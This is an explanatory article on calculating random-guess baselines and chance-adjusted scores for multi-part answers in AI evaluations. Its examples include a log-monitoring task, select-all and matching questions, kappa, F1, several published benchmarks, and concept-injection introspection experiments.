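# Random-Guess Baselines for Multi-Part Answers in AI Evaluation

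## What is a random-guess baseline?

A random-guess baseline is the expected score of a guesser that follows a stated rule and knows nothing about the questions. Evaluators use it as a floor, because a system that scores no higher has shown no ability on that test, even if its raw percentage looks high. The baseline is easy to calculate for an ordinary multiple-choice question: with four options, a blind guess is right 25% of the time. Calculating it takes more care when an answer has several parts and the grader gives credit only if every part is right.

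Suppose an agent, meaning an AI system that carries out a job over many steps, has left a log of 20 steps. A second system, the monitor, reads the log and reports whether a fault occurred, which of 5 types it was, and at which step it happened. If every combination is allowed, there are 2 × 5 × 20 = 200 possible reports, and only one is right for a given log, so picking a report at random would be right 0.5% of the time. A monitor that gets the whole report right on 10% of logs is right twenty times as often as that. It still gets something wrong on 90% of logs, so it is not reliable enough to use alone, but it does much better than chance. A score of 10% on a test with ten options per question would be no better than blind guessing.

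Each separately scored part of such an answer is a field, and an answer with two or more fields is a multi-part answer. Joint accuracy is the share of items (here, logs) on which every field is correct. Joint chance is the probability that a stated guesser gets every field of an item right. In this example, joint chance is 1 in 200.

Some graders instead give partial credit for each correct field, which can raise the baseline a lot. If each of the three fields is worth a third of a mark, a random guesser averages (1/2 + 1/5 + 1/20) / 3, or 25%. *Random Guess Scores* (Jordan, 2009) makes the same comparison for student quizzes. If a question has five options and students know that exactly two are correct, a guesser who ticks two at random averages 40% with partial credit and 10% without it.

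### Whose guess?

Random-guess baselines in AI evaluation usually assume a uniform guesser, which picks each permitted answer with equal probability. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, define the standard random baseline as the expected accuracy of guessing labels uniformly at random, which is 1/m when there are m possible labels. This figure does not depend on how often each label is correct, because the guesser has a 1/m chance of picking the correct label whichever one it is.

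Different guessers get different scores on the same questions. Jordan's guesser knows nothing about the subject but uses everything the instructions reveal, so if the quiz requires two ticks, it makes exactly two. Without that information, it would also have to guess how many boxes to tick. If it tossed a coin for each of the five boxes, its chance of a fully correct answer would drop from 10% to 1 in 32, about 3%. Retries raise the score. Suppose the student gets three attempts, worth full marks, two thirds and one third, and learns after each miss only that the answer was wrong. The guesser's expected score on the two-out-of-five question, with credit only for complete answers, is then 20%.

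Researchers often try many prompts (wordings of the instructions and examples that a model receives) and report the best result, so Yauney and Mimno propose comparing that result with the best of an equal number of random guessers. On 100 questions with two possible answers, one uniform guesser has an expected score of 50%, but the best of ten has an expected score of 57.5%. A guesser might also ignore the log and always name the last step. Each of these guessers has a definite expected score, but "chance" has none unless the guesser is specified.

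The uniform guesser also works only for closed fields, which have a known list of permitted values to pick from, like the 5 fault types or the 20 steps. Open fields, such as free text or most numbers, have no such list. If the monitor had to describe the fault in its own words, we couldn't compute 1/m, and a baseline for that field would need a guesser that follows a different rule.

Even for a closed field, a uniform-chance baseline depends too much on the length of the list. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a survey of ways to measure agreement between people who label texts, repeat an old complaint that adding categories nobody uses makes the result look better under uniform chance. In the monitoring task, adding five fault types that never occur would lower the joint chance from 1 in 200 to 1 in 400, even though a monitor that ignored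 them would have the same job as before.

Evaluations sometimes include two other baselines besides the random one. A human baseline is people's score on the same items. A simple-model baseline is the score of a basic system that does read the item, such as a keyword search.

### The chance-adjusted score

Raw scores from tests with different chance levels are hard to compare, and the usual remedy is to rescale them. Start with the distance between chance and a perfect score, which is 1 − chance. This is all the room there is for doing better than the guesser. The system has covered score − chance of that distance. Dividing one by the other gives

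chance-adjusted score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

which is 0 at chance and 1 when everything is right. A system that gets 40% on four-option questions has an adjusted score of (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.20, or 20%.

A simple model of the test-taker leads to the same formula. Pink, Meisel and colleagues (2026) use it in *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification* to simulate medical exams with five options per question. An examinee knows the answer with probability k and otherwise guesses uniformly, so the probability of a correct answer is k + (1 − k)/5. Replacing 1/5 with the chance score and solving for k gives the chance-adjusted score. With four options, a system that knows 20 of 100 answers and guesses the other 80 gets 20 more right on average, for a total of 40.

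The adjustment barely changes the monitor's score, which goes from 10% to (0.10 − 0.005) / 0.995, or about 9.5%. A system that gets 55% on yes/no questions, where chance is 50%, has a similar adjusted score of 10%. But the monitor's result is stronger evidence that the system has some ability. On 100 items, random guessing reaches 55% on yes/no questions quite often, while guessing uniformly would almost never get ten of the 200-way reports fully correct.

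The adjusted score can also be negative, which means the system got fewer answers right than a random guesser would on average. Its minimum is −chance / (1 − chance), when every answer is wrong. For four options the minimum is −1/3, and for a yes/no question it is −1. Reversing every answer from a detector that scores −1 would make it always right. A small negative score is usually bad luck, but a large one over many items points to something systematic, such as a false belief that steers the system away from the correct option. This warning sign nearly disappears with multi-part answers. The monitor's adjusted score can't fall below about −0.5%, so a thoroughly misled monitor scores much the same as one that guesses.

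### Correction for guessing

This formula dates back about a century in educational testing. When multiple-choice tests became common, critics objected that examinees could get marks by guessing and that scores were higher than on comparable fill-in-the-blank tests. The standard response was to deduct a fraction of a mark for each wrong answer. *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items* (Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow, 2023), a review of 258 sources, traces the rule to Holzinger in 1924.

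Frary (1988), in *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, explains the reasoning. With four choices, a blind guesser gets about one question right for every three wrong. Taking off one point for every three wrong answers therefore cancels the expected gain. In general the corrected score is

R − W / (C − 1)

where R is the number right, W the number wrong and C the number of choices. Someone who guesses on all 40 questions of a four-choice test expects 10 right and 30 wrong, and 10 − 30/3 = 0.

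If the test-taker answers every question, the corrected score is the chance-adjusted score multiplied by the number of questions. The system with 40 right and 60 wrong gets 40 − 60/3 = 20 out of 100, as before. The two scores can differ when there are blanks, so the choice between them matters for an AI system that may decline to answer. In another of Frary's examples, an examinee taking a 50-item, five-choice test gets 25 questions right and 12 wrong, and leaves 13 blank. The correction gives 22 points, or 44%. Putting the raw 50% into the chance-adjusted formula gives 37.5%, because that formula treats the 13 blanks as wrong guesses.

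Frary calls "correction for guessing" a severe misnomer, because the result does not estimate what the examinee would have scored without guessing. The correction assumes that an examinee either knows the answer or guesses blindly, which Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called "usually totally implausible". Examinees can often rule out an option. Frary's example is an examinee who knows none of the answers to 15 four-choice questions but can eliminate one wrong option on each. Guessing among the remaining three yields, on average, 5 right and 10 wrong, for a corrected score of 1⅔ instead of zero. Misinformation has the opposite effect, because an examinee who eliminates the correct option will answer wrongly and lose a third of a point. The Educational Testing Service's *Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions* adds that preferences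 for certain answer positions and differences in willingness to gamble also weaken the model.

Reading the chance-adjusted score as the share of items a system "knows" is even less reliable for multi-part answers, where partial knowledge is normal. For example, a monitor might always report correctly whether a fault occurred but have no information about the type or the step. If it guesses those two fields uniformly, it gets 1 report in 100 fully right, and its chance-adjusted score is about 0.5%, even though it has mastered one of the three fields. It therefore seems safer to treat the adjusted score as a position on a scale between chance and perfection.

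The adjustment also does not change how examinees rank on a given test. Pink and colleagues scored the same simulated exams in three ways: one point per correct answer, Holzinger's correction, and a full point off for each mistake. On a five-option question, a blind guesser's expected score is 0.20, 0 and −0.60 points respectively. When every examinee answered every question and the pass marks were equivalent across the three scales, the same people passed. The adjustment does give tests with different chance levels a common zero.

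Those three figures also show that defining a baseline requires specifying the scoring rule as well as the guesser. Kanzow and colleagues found 21 scoring rules for single-answer questions. With five options, the blind guesser's expected score ranges from −2.2 points per question under the harshest rule to +0.84 under the most generous. A baseline is also only an average, so any one guesser can score above or below it. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early handbook of employment testing, recommended adding questions because a longer two-choice test narrows the range of scores that guessing alone can produce.

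### Cohen's kappa

Researchers use the same formula when people label data by hand. Two people, called coders, label the same items independently, and the researchers measure how often the labels match. Some labels match by luck, so the formula uses observed agreement in place of the score and the agreement expected by luck in place of the chance score. The best-known measure of this kind is Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960.

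Where kappa differs from a uniform guess is in the chance term. Artstein and Poesio illustrate this with two coders who sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information. The coders agree on 70. One of them called 30 of the utterances statements and the other called 40 statements. Three measures use the same formula on these data but imagine different guessers:

| Measure | How the imagined guessers behave | Expected agreement | Adjusted agreement |
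|---|---|---|---|
| S | Both use every label equally often | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Scott's pi | Both use the labels as often as the two coders did on average | 0.545 | 0.341 |
| Cohen's kappa | Each uses the labels as often as one particular coder did | 0.54 | 0.348 |

Kappa's expected agreement is the chance that both say "statement" (0.3 × 0.4) plus the chance that both say "request" (0.7 × 0.6).

The gap is modest here because the labels are fairly balanced, but it widens when one label dominates. The University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease* describes two doctors judging whether caesarean sections were appropriate. Chance agreement is 50% if both answers are equally likely, but 68% if each doctor says "appropriate" 80% of the time. Artstein and Poesio give a more imbalanced example, with 95% statements and 5% requests, where expected agreement is 90.5%. Coders who agree on 90%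 of items then have a kappa slightly below zero, but they would score 0.80 against a uniform guess. Kappa seems the better guide in this example, because if each coder labeled 5 items in 100 as requests and they agreed on 90 items, they never agreed on a request.

An AI evaluation can use kappa by treating the answer key as one of the coders. The imagined guesser then gives each answer as often as the system did, but assigns the answers to items at random. A monitor that replies "fault" to every log gets a kappa of exactly zero on any test that contains logs with and without faults, even if nearly all of them have faults and its raw accuracy is close to 100%. However, the chance level depends on the system under test, so two monitors with the same accuracy can have different kappas.

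Researchers have long disagreed about which chance term to use. Artstein and Poesio cite Brennan and Prediger's 1981 argument that a uniform distribution is the best model of chance if nobody has independent prior knowledge of how common each category is. Artstein and Poesio reply that researchers can still estimate the frequencies afterwards from the data. Their reply is stronger when there is an answer key, because the evaluator can count how often each answer is correct. An advantage of the uniform guess is that anyone can compute it from the answer format alone, before any system has taken the test.

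## How is the chance of getting every field right calculated?

For a uniform guesser, joint chance is a matter of counting. Take the number of complete answers that the grader would accept and divide it by the number that the instructions allow. If the guesser fills in each field independently and every combination is allowed, this is the same as multiplying the chances for the separate fields:

joint chance = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

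Here k is the number of fields and pᵢ is the probability of guessing field i correctly. For the monitor's three-field report, the product is 1/2 × 1/5 × 1/20 = 1/200.

This product rule requires the guesses to be independent, but the correct answers can be related. Suppose one of the five fault types nearly always occurs late in a log. A guesser that doesn't know this still has a 1 in 20 chance of naming the right step, whether or not it named the right type. The rule fails if the instructions forbid some combinations, such as naming a fault type for a log with no fault, because the guesser then has fewer answers to pick from.

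Joint chance shrinks quickly as fields are added. A guesser gets all of ten yes/no fields right once in 1,024 tries, although it would average 50% with partial credit. Lenient grading raises joint chance. If the grader accepts a step number that is off by one, three of the 20 steps are acceptable for most faults, and the monitor's joint chance rises from 0.5% to 1.5%.

### Ticking several options

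Many questions ask for every option that applies. If the instructions say that exactly n of the m options are correct, the guesser picks one of the possible sets of n, and its chance of a fully correct answer is

1 / C(m, n), where C(m, n) = m! / (n! (m − n)!)

C(m, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from m. With five options and two correct, there are 10 ways, so a random guess has a 1 in 10 chance of being right, the 10% in Jordan's quiz example. If n isn't given in the instructions, there are 2^m possible sets of ticks, so with five options the chance falls to 1/2^5, or 1/32.

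Stating how many options are correct makes a random guess more likely to be right, and the size of the increase depends on that number. With ten options, a correct guess becomes about four times as likely if five are correct (1/252 against 1/1,024) and about a hundred times as likely if only one is (1/10 against 1/1,024). To calculate the chance level, an evaluator therefore needs the exact wording of the instructions as well as the list of options.

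The 1/2^m formula assumes that the guesser tosses a fair coin for each option. Jordan gives a more general version for a guesser that ticks each option with probability p:

p^n × (1 − p)^(m − n)

The result depends on how many options are correct unless p = 1/2. For example, a guesser that ticks each of five options with probability 0.4 succeeds 3.5% of the time when two are correct and 1.5% of the time when four are. If a blank answer is not allowed, the result needs a small correction because there are 2^m − 1 possible sets instead of 2^m.

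*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) uses this format to test how well AI models understand reports about cyberattacks. Each question has up to six options, and a model gets credit only if it selects all the correct ones and no others. The researchers estimate that random guessing would score about 1.7%, close to 1/2^6. The models they tested scored between 43% and 53%. Someone who mistook these for six-option questions with one correct answer would assume a chance level of 17%, ten times too high.

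With partial credit, the baseline is n/m when students know n, or 40% in the same example. When they don't know n, the baseline depends on how the grader treats extra ticks. Jordan lets them tick as many options as they like but marks only the worst n ticks, so someone who ticks all five boxes gets nothing. The coin-tossing guesser then averages 20.3%. If the grader instead marked each box separately, giving credit for leaving a wrong option blank, the same guesser would average 50%.

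### Putting labels in boxes

Another common format has n boxes to fill from a list of m labels. Jordan considers drag-and-drop quiz questions, but matching two lists or putting events in order works the same way. If the guesser may reuse labels, each box is an independent field with m options, and the joint chance is (1/m)^n. For four labels and four boxes, that is 1/256.

If each label can go in only one box, the guesser has m choices for the first box, m − 1 for the next and so on. Joint chance is then

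(m − n)! / m!

which is 1/24 for four labels and four boxes. The ban on reuse makes a fully correct guess more than ten times as likely, because it eliminates 232 of the 256 possible answers, all of them wrong. With two spare labels, so six labels for four boxes, joint chance is 1/360 without reuse and 1/1,296 with it.

Reuse makes no difference to partial credit. Any given box has a 1 in m chance of getting its own label, so the guesser averages 25% with four labels either way. The 24 arrangements without reuse show how this works out. Nine have no label in the right place, eight have one, six have two and one has all four, which averages to one label in four. (Exactly three right is impossible, because the last label would have nowhere else to go.)

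| Format | Joint chance | Example | Joint chance in the example | Chance with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tick n of m options, n known | 1/C(m, n) | 5 options, 2 correct | 10% | 40% |
| Tick any number of m options | 1/2^m | 5 options, 2 correct | 3.1% | 20.3% |
| Fill n boxes from m labels, reuse allowed | (1/m)^n | 4 boxes, 4 labels | 0.4% | 25% |
| Fill n boxes from m labels, no reuse | (m − n)!/m! | 4 boxes, 4 labels | 4.2% | 25% |

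Formulas like these are worth checking against a small case counted by hand. Two of the partial-credit formulas in Jordan's report contain mistakes. The one for an unknown number of correct options has an index the wrong way round and gives 29.7% for the example in the table. The correct figure, found by going through all 32 possible answers, is 20.3%. The formula for labels without reuse gives too high a figure when some labels are left over. For three labels and two boxes, it gives 1/2 instead of 1/3.

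*MyCulture* (Hew, Low and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of knowledge about Malaysian culture, has a larger error of this kind. It rewrites ordinary multiple-choice questions as select-all, ordering and matching questions to make guessing harder. For four statements, it gives the chance of a correct guess as 1/15 for select-all, 1/64 for ordering and 1/576 for matching. The 1/15 is right if a blank answer is not allowed. The 1/64 counts every ordering of one, two, three or four statements, but a guesser who is told to put all four in order has only 24 orderings to choose from.

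The matching figure is further off. It comes from multiplying 4 × 4 ways to choose the first pair by 3 × 3 for the second, 2 × 2 for the third and 1 for the last, which gives 576. That counts each matching 24 times, once for every order in which its four pairs can be listed. There are only 576/24 = 24 different matchings, so the chance is 4.2% instead of 0.17%.

These chance levels affect how the benchmark's results should be interpreted. Hew and colleagues found that every model scored at least 17 points lower on the rewritten questions, and concluded that the ordinary format creates an illusion of competence. The smallest drop was for Qwen3 1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, which went from 36.7% to 19.4%. If all the original questions had four options and all the rewritten ones had four statements, chance fell from 25% to somewhere between 4.2% and 6.7%. The model's chance-adjusted score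 was then 15.5% before the change and between 13.6% and 15.9% after it, so the lower chance level explains almost all of the drop. For GPT-4o, the best model in the comparison, the adjusted score still falls from 57% to about 35%, so most of the stronger models' losses don't seem to come from the lower chance level.

Two models, Llama-3.2 3B (2.7%) and SeaLLMs-v3 1.5B (0.8%), scored below chance on the rewritten questions. Small models often give malformed answers, which a random guesser never does. When Hew and colleagues made the models use a fixed output format, those scores rose to 17.9% and 8.1%.

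### From one item to a whole test

Items in the same test often have different numbers of options. The joint chance for the test is then the mean of the items' joint chances, which means multiplying the fields' chances within each item before averaging across items. Averaging first gives a different number.

Suppose a test has two items with two fields each. Both fields have 2 options in one item and 10 in the other. The chance of guessing both fields right is 1/4 for the first item and 1/100 for the second, so the baseline for the test is their mean, 13%. Averaging the field chances first gives (1/2 + 1/10)/2 = 0.3 per field, and 0.3 × 0.3 is 9%, which is too low. Averaging the number of options first gives six per field and an even lower result of 1/36, or 2.8%.

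The shortcut of averaging the field chances over the whole test first gives too low a number here because the easy fields are together in one item. If each item instead had one field with 2 options and one with 10, both items would have a joint chance of 1/20, so the true figure would be 5%, but the shortcut would still give 9%. In general, the mean of the products equals the product of the means plus the covariance of the field chances, which is positive when easily guessed fields occur together and negative when they are spread out. Partial credit avoids the problem because averages can be added in any order.

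The same effect occurs in the monitoring task when logs vary in length. If half the logs have 5 steps and half have 35, the average is still 20 steps. But joint chance is 1/50 for the short logs and 1/350 for the long ones, so the mean joint chance is 1.1%, more than twice the 0.5% calculated from the average length.

In *TRIAD*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this calculation properly for a benchmark about ambiguity. For each question, an AI model has to interpret a scene from a text, an image and a sound clip together. The 327 questions are divided into 86 groups of two, three, four or eight. Questions in a group share a scene but differ in some way that changes the correct answer, such as which word the speaker stresses. A group counts as correct only if the model gets every question in it right, so we can treat each group as a multi-part answer with one field per question.

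Each question has between 2 and 8 options. For each group, Kang and colleagues multiply the chances of guessing each question correctly, based on its actual number of options, then average the results over the 86 groups. This gives 2.2%, compared with 24.3% for single questions. A simpler calculation, raising 24.3% to the power of 3.8 (the average group size), would have given about 0.5%.

Most of the difference comes from the small groups. If every question had four options, a guesser would get 1 in 16 pairs fully right but only 1 in 65,536 groups of eight. The 23 pairs would account for about 80% of the overall baseline, even though they contain only 14% of the questions. The 2.2% also assumes the guesser doesn't know that the answers within a group are supposed to differ.

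The product rule also helps interpret real scores. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.4% of single questions right but only 71.2% of groups. A model that got each question right with probability 0.904, independently of the rest, would get about 69% of groups right, slightly less than Gemini did. Averaged over 14 models, group accuracy fell from 51.8% for pairs to 8.9% for groups of eight, while accuracy on single questions hardly changed. We would expect drops like these from errors scattered at random, though Kang and colleagues take them as evidence that models fail to apply the same rule consistently across a scene.

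The comparison with people is better evidence for the claim. On a sample of 100 questions, people got 95.1% of questions and 91.6% of groups right. If their errors were independent, they would have got only about 83% of groups right, assuming the sample had the same mix of group sizes as the full benchmark. People's errors therefore seem to be concentrated in a few scenes, while Gemini's are spread almost as widely as independent errors would be.

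### Adjusting a test item by item

*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) applies the product rule to answers that mix several kinds of field. The benchmark has 142 questions about rules Australian clinicians must follow, such as which medicines the government subsidises and what doctors may bill for. Epstein tested 28 models, which filled in a form with named fields. An answer counted as correct only if every field matched the answer key exactly. The main scores cover 137 of the questions, because the guidelines give no firm answer to the other five.

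| Kind of field | Number of fields | Chance assigned to each |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 85 | 1/2 |
| Closed list of N options | 14 | 1/N |
| Number | 103 | 0 |
| Free text | 26 | 0 |

Epstein multiplies these values to get a joint chance c for each question. He then calculates a chance-adjusted score for each question and averages the scores. A correct answer scores 1 whatever c is. A wrong answer scores the minimum, −c/(1 − c), which ranges from −1 for a single yes/no field to 0 when c is 0.

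As a result, the adjusted score depends on which questions a model gets wrong as well as how many. Subtracting one overall chance level from every model's score would never change their order, but Epstein's method can. These are some of the scores for models that saw only the question, without the text of the relevant rule:

| Model | Correct answers (%) | Chance-adjusted score (%) |
|---|---|---|
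| GPT-6 Astra Pro (OpenAI) | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 92.0 | 91.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 83.9 | 81.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 83.2 | 82.1 |
| Mistral Small (Mistral) | 53.3 | 50.6 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash (Alibaba) | 53.3 | 48.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 51.5 | 45.6 |

GPT-6 Astra Pro missed ten questions and lost no points, so the chance of guessing each of them correctly must have been zero or very close to it. GPT-6 Astra missed eleven and lost 0.8 points, about the penalty for one wrong answer to a yes/no question. Mistral Small and Qwen 3.8 Flash have the same score before penalties, but Qwen's errors fell more often on questions that were easy to guess, so its penalties equal those for about seven missed yes/no questions, compared with about four for Mistral. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 swap places in the ranking.

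These changes in ranking are weak evidence about which model is better. The 95% confidence intervals for Mistral Small and Qwen 3.8 Flash are each more than 16 points wide, and Epstein found no statistically reliable difference between any two of the top five models in his main comparison. Llama 4 Maverick's loss of 5.9 points is more useful, because it shows that guessing can noticeably affect a weak model's score even on a test where most fields supposedly can't be guessed.

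The method penalizes models for declining to answer when they are unsure. AusClinBench lets a model decline but counts a declined question as not correct. Under Epstein's formula, declining a yes/no question therefore scores −1, the same as a wrong answer.

### Open fields

Nearly half of AusClinBench's fields are numbers, so its adjusted scores depend a lot on the decision to give numbers a chance of zero. Multiplying the fields' chances together gives zero if any one of them is zero. For example, one published question asks whether a clinic may put patients' praise on its website, and what the maximum fine is for an individual. The answers are no and 60,000 Australian dollars. A guesser has an even chance on the yes/no part, but the chance for the fine is set to zero, so the chance for the whole question is zero.

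Setting the chance of a correct guess to zero is sensible if a number could be almost anything. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) has a rubric for rating how easily an AI system could pass a test by guessing, and decimal numbers are in its safest category. But the rubric also covers "semi-informed" guessing and guesses at common values, such as the p-values that researchers often report. Its threshold for a moderate problem is an expected pass rate of 10%.

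Some of the numbers in AusClinBench have very few plausible values. One question asks for the minimum number of years that an Aboriginal teenager should take preventive treatment after acute rheumatic fever. Of the 28 models, 19 gave the current rule of 5 years and 8 gave an older rule of 10 years. Anyone who knew the answer was one of those two would have a 50% chance of guessing correctly. Epstein also checked the wrong answers from an early run with ten models. He could classify 153 of them but not another 418. Of those he classified, 88% matched a real rule that was out of date or from another country. Not all of these answers were numbers, but they suggest that models often choose between a handful of known rules.

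I would call zero slightly too low for a guesser that knows nothing about medicine and much too low for a semi-informed one. The ignorant guesser has no reason to narrow the answer down to 5 or 10 years. Picking a whole number of years from 1 to 20 would give it a 5% chance, and it might do better by favouring round numbers. Narrowing the choice to two values takes some medical knowledge, which is part of what the test is meant to measure.

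If each number had ten plausible values, a wrong answer to a question with a single number would score −1/9 instead of 0. GPT-6 Astra Pro missed ten questions, so its adjusted score would fall by at most 0.8 points. Mistral Small missed 64, so its score would fall by at most 5.2 points. Treating the chance of guessing a number as zero therefore makes little difference to the top models' scores, but it could raise the weaker models' scores by several points.

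An evaluator can also turn an open field into a closed one. Epstein did this for eleven questions after noticing that exact matching rejected correct answers that were worded differently from the key, such as "the entire limb" instead of "entire_limb". He gave each question a list of options, including wrong answers that models had given earlier, and ran the models again. The chance of guessing the converted fields correctly rose from zero to between 1.3% and 25%.

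The main round of conversions covered nine questions and raised every model's score by 0.3 to 4.8 points. Blind guessing could explain only part of the larger gains, because even with a 25% chance on all nine questions, a guesser would gain an average of 1.6 points over the whole test. The rest could come from accepting answers that exact matching had rejected, or from answers being easier to recognise than to produce. Epstein says his data can't separate the two. On one question, the number of models answering correctly rose from 0 to 27 out of 28.

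Kang and colleagues made the opposite change and removed the options from their questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on single questions dropped from 90.4% to 18.4%. The loss of lucky guesses can't explain much of that drop, since the model's chance-adjusted score with the options was already 87%. They give no random baseline for the open version, so readers can't compare the 18.4% with random guessing.

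Another approach is to limit the open field so that its possible answers can be counted. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) does this for puzzles in which a language model must complete a partly specified mathematical structure. A puzzle can have several acceptable answers and, without a size limit, infinitely many possible ones. The paper sets a maximum size, then divides the number of acceptable answers by the number of possible answers within that size.

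The limit is partly arbitrary, and it changes the result. In the rheumatic fever question, allowing 1 to 40 years instead of 1 to 20 would halve the chance of a correct guess. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* therefore fixes the limit for each type of puzzle, reports it with the results and tests how much it affects them. It also warns that guessing could score above its baseline, because a guesser that ignores the puzzle's constraints might still favour some answers over others. An evaluator could do the same for numbers by stating a range for each field and giving the adjusted score for two or three different ranges.

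## What is chance level when a system must detect something and then describe it?

Many monitoring tasks begin with a yes/no question, such as whether a log contains a fault, and require details only if the answer is yes. The chance level depends on prevalence, the share of test items that contain the thing to be detected. This is true even when only the yes/no answer is scored.

### Detection alone

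Suppose 50 of 1,000 logs contain a fault, a prevalence of 5%. A monitor catches 40 of the 50 faults and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 clean logs. It judges 895 logs correctly, so its accuracy is 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% a program would get by always answering "no fault".

In general, a guesser that says yes with probability q at prevalence π has an expected accuracy of

πq + (1 − π)(1 − q)

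At 5% prevalence, this is 50% for a coin-flipper, 95% for a guesser that never says yes and 5% for one that always does.

Balanced accuracy removes this dependence by averaging the share of faulty logs flagged and the share of clean logs passed. The guesser gets q on faulty logs and 1 − q on clean ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50% for any q and π. The monitor gets 80% and 90%, which average 85%.

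Some detectors give each log a suspicion score instead of a yes or no. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty log gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 at any prevalence.

Average precision also works on scores, but its chance level follows the prevalence. Precision is the share of flagged logs that really are faulty. To calculate average precision, sort the logs from most to least suspicious, go down the list, note the precision so far at each faulty log, and average those figures. If the order is random, the result is close to the prevalence, or 5% here. It is slightly higher in small tests, because the precision only counts at places where a fault has just turned up. With P faulty logs out of N, the exact expected value is

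(1/N) × [H + (P − 1)(N − H)/(N − 1)], where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N

This gives 5.6% for 50 faults in 1,000 logs but 9.0% for 5 faults in 100.

The F1 score combines precision with recall, the share of faults caught:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A guesser that always says yes has a recall of 1 and a precision of π, so its F1 is 2π/(1 + π), or 9.5% at 5% prevalence. Saying yes less often lowers the F1, but only slightly at first, and the coin-flipper still gets about 9.1%. The monitor's F1 of 43% is far above chance, though it looks poor beside its accuracy. At 50% prevalence, always saying yes gives an F1 of 67%, so a detector with an F1 of 60% would do worse than a guesser. Chance-level F1 also depends on which answer counts as yes. If 95% of logs are clean and the evaluator treats clean logs as the thing to find, a program that calls every log clean has an F1 of 97%.

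| Measure | Guesser | Chance value | At 5% prevalence | At 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Always says no | 1 − π | 95% | 50% |
| Accuracy | Flips a coin | 1/2 | 50% | 50% |
| Balanced accuracy | Any | 1/2 | 50% | 50% |
| AUC | Random scores | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average precision | Random scores | About π | About 5% | About 50% |
| F1 | Always says yes | 2π/(1 + π) | 9.5% | 67% |

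These values assume that the grader judges each item separately. More lenient rules can raise them substantially. Suppose a detector monitors a machine and can raise an alarm every second, and that faults last 100 seconds each and take up 5% of the time. If the grader judges every second separately, a detector that raises alarms at random 2% of the time has an F1 of about 3%. A more lenient grader might give credit for all 100 seconds of a fault if the detector flags any of them, on the grounds that one alarm is enough to alert the operator. The chance that the random detector raises no alarm in 100 seconds is 0.98^100, or 13%, so it catches 87% of the faults. Its F1 rises to 77%.

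### Adding a description

Now suppose the monitor must also describe any fault that it reports. On a faulty log, a guesser has to say yes, with probability q, and then guess the description, with probability g. On a clean log it only has to say no. Its joint chance is therefore

πqg + (1 − π)(1 − q)

With 5 fault types and 20 steps, the chance g of guessing both the type and the step of a fault correctly is 1/100. If half the logs are faulty, a guesser that flips a coin to decide whether to report a fault scores 25.25% on average, with 0.25 percentage points from the faulty logs and 25 from the clean ones. Always answering "nothing there" scores 50%, and always reporting a fault scores 0.5% on average. "Nothing there" is the best guess here unless more than about 99% of the logs are faulty.

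A single joint score is therefore hard to interpret. A monitor that fully describes the fault in 30% of faulty logs and correctly reports no fault in 70% of clean ones has a joint accuracy of 50% on this test, the same as the program that never reports anything. Balanced accuracy, which averages the two rates, doesn't distinguish them either, because it is equivalent to setting π to 0.5.

The difference is obvious when faulty and clean logs have separate scores and baselines. On faulty logs alone, the program that never reports anything gets 0%, the coin-flipper gets 0.5% and no guesser can expect more than 1%, so the monitor's 30% is far above chance. Its 70% on clean logs means it raises false alarms on 30% of them, which an operator might find unacceptable.

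The false-alarm rate also gives a fairer baseline for the faulty logs. We can compare a system whose false-alarm rate is f with a guesser that flags each log with probability f. That guesser gets the complete answer right on f × g of the faulty logs, or 0.3% for this monitor. The baseline is higher for systems that raise more false alarms.

### Locations

When the description is a place in a list of n steps or sentences, g is simply 1/n.

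The chance that a random click hits its target is the target's share of the screen area. A button of 96 × 32 pixels on a screen of 1,920 × 1,080 covers about 0.15% of it, so a random click hits the button about once in 675 tries. If several buttons are acceptable, their shares add up. The baseline for a whole test is the mean share over all its targets, and a few large targets can account for most of it. In a test with 99 such buttons and one panel that fills half the screen, the mean is 0.65%, and the panel contributes more than three quarters of that.

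Boxes are harder, because a system's box will rarely match the correct one exactly. A common rule accepts the answer if the area shared by the two boxes is at least half of the total area they cover. For example, a square image might contain a square target one tenth as wide, placed away from the edges. If the guesser knows the target's size and only has to place the box, at least two thirds of its box must overlap the target. The chance of that is about 0.3%, compared with 1% for a random click landing in the target.

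A guesser that must also choose the box's width and height will usually do worse, and how much worse depends on the sizes it tries. There is rarely a simple formula for this, so simulation is the practical method. The evaluator states a rule for drawing random boxes, draws perhaps 100,000 for each image and counts how many would pass. If the true chance of passing is 0.3%, about 300 boxes will pass, which is enough to estimate that chance with a typical error of about 6% of its value.

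### Noticing an inserted concept

Most of these problems arise in experiments on introspection in language models. Researchers insert a concept into a model's internal state, then test whether the model can detect it, name it or locate it.

A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called activations, which it recalculates in a series of layers. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded a model's activations for prompts such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. The difference, called a concept vector, roughly represents the idea of bread. He then added this vector to the model's activations during a different conversation that hadn't mentioned bread. In the prompt, he told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it, and asked whether it detected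 one and what it was about.

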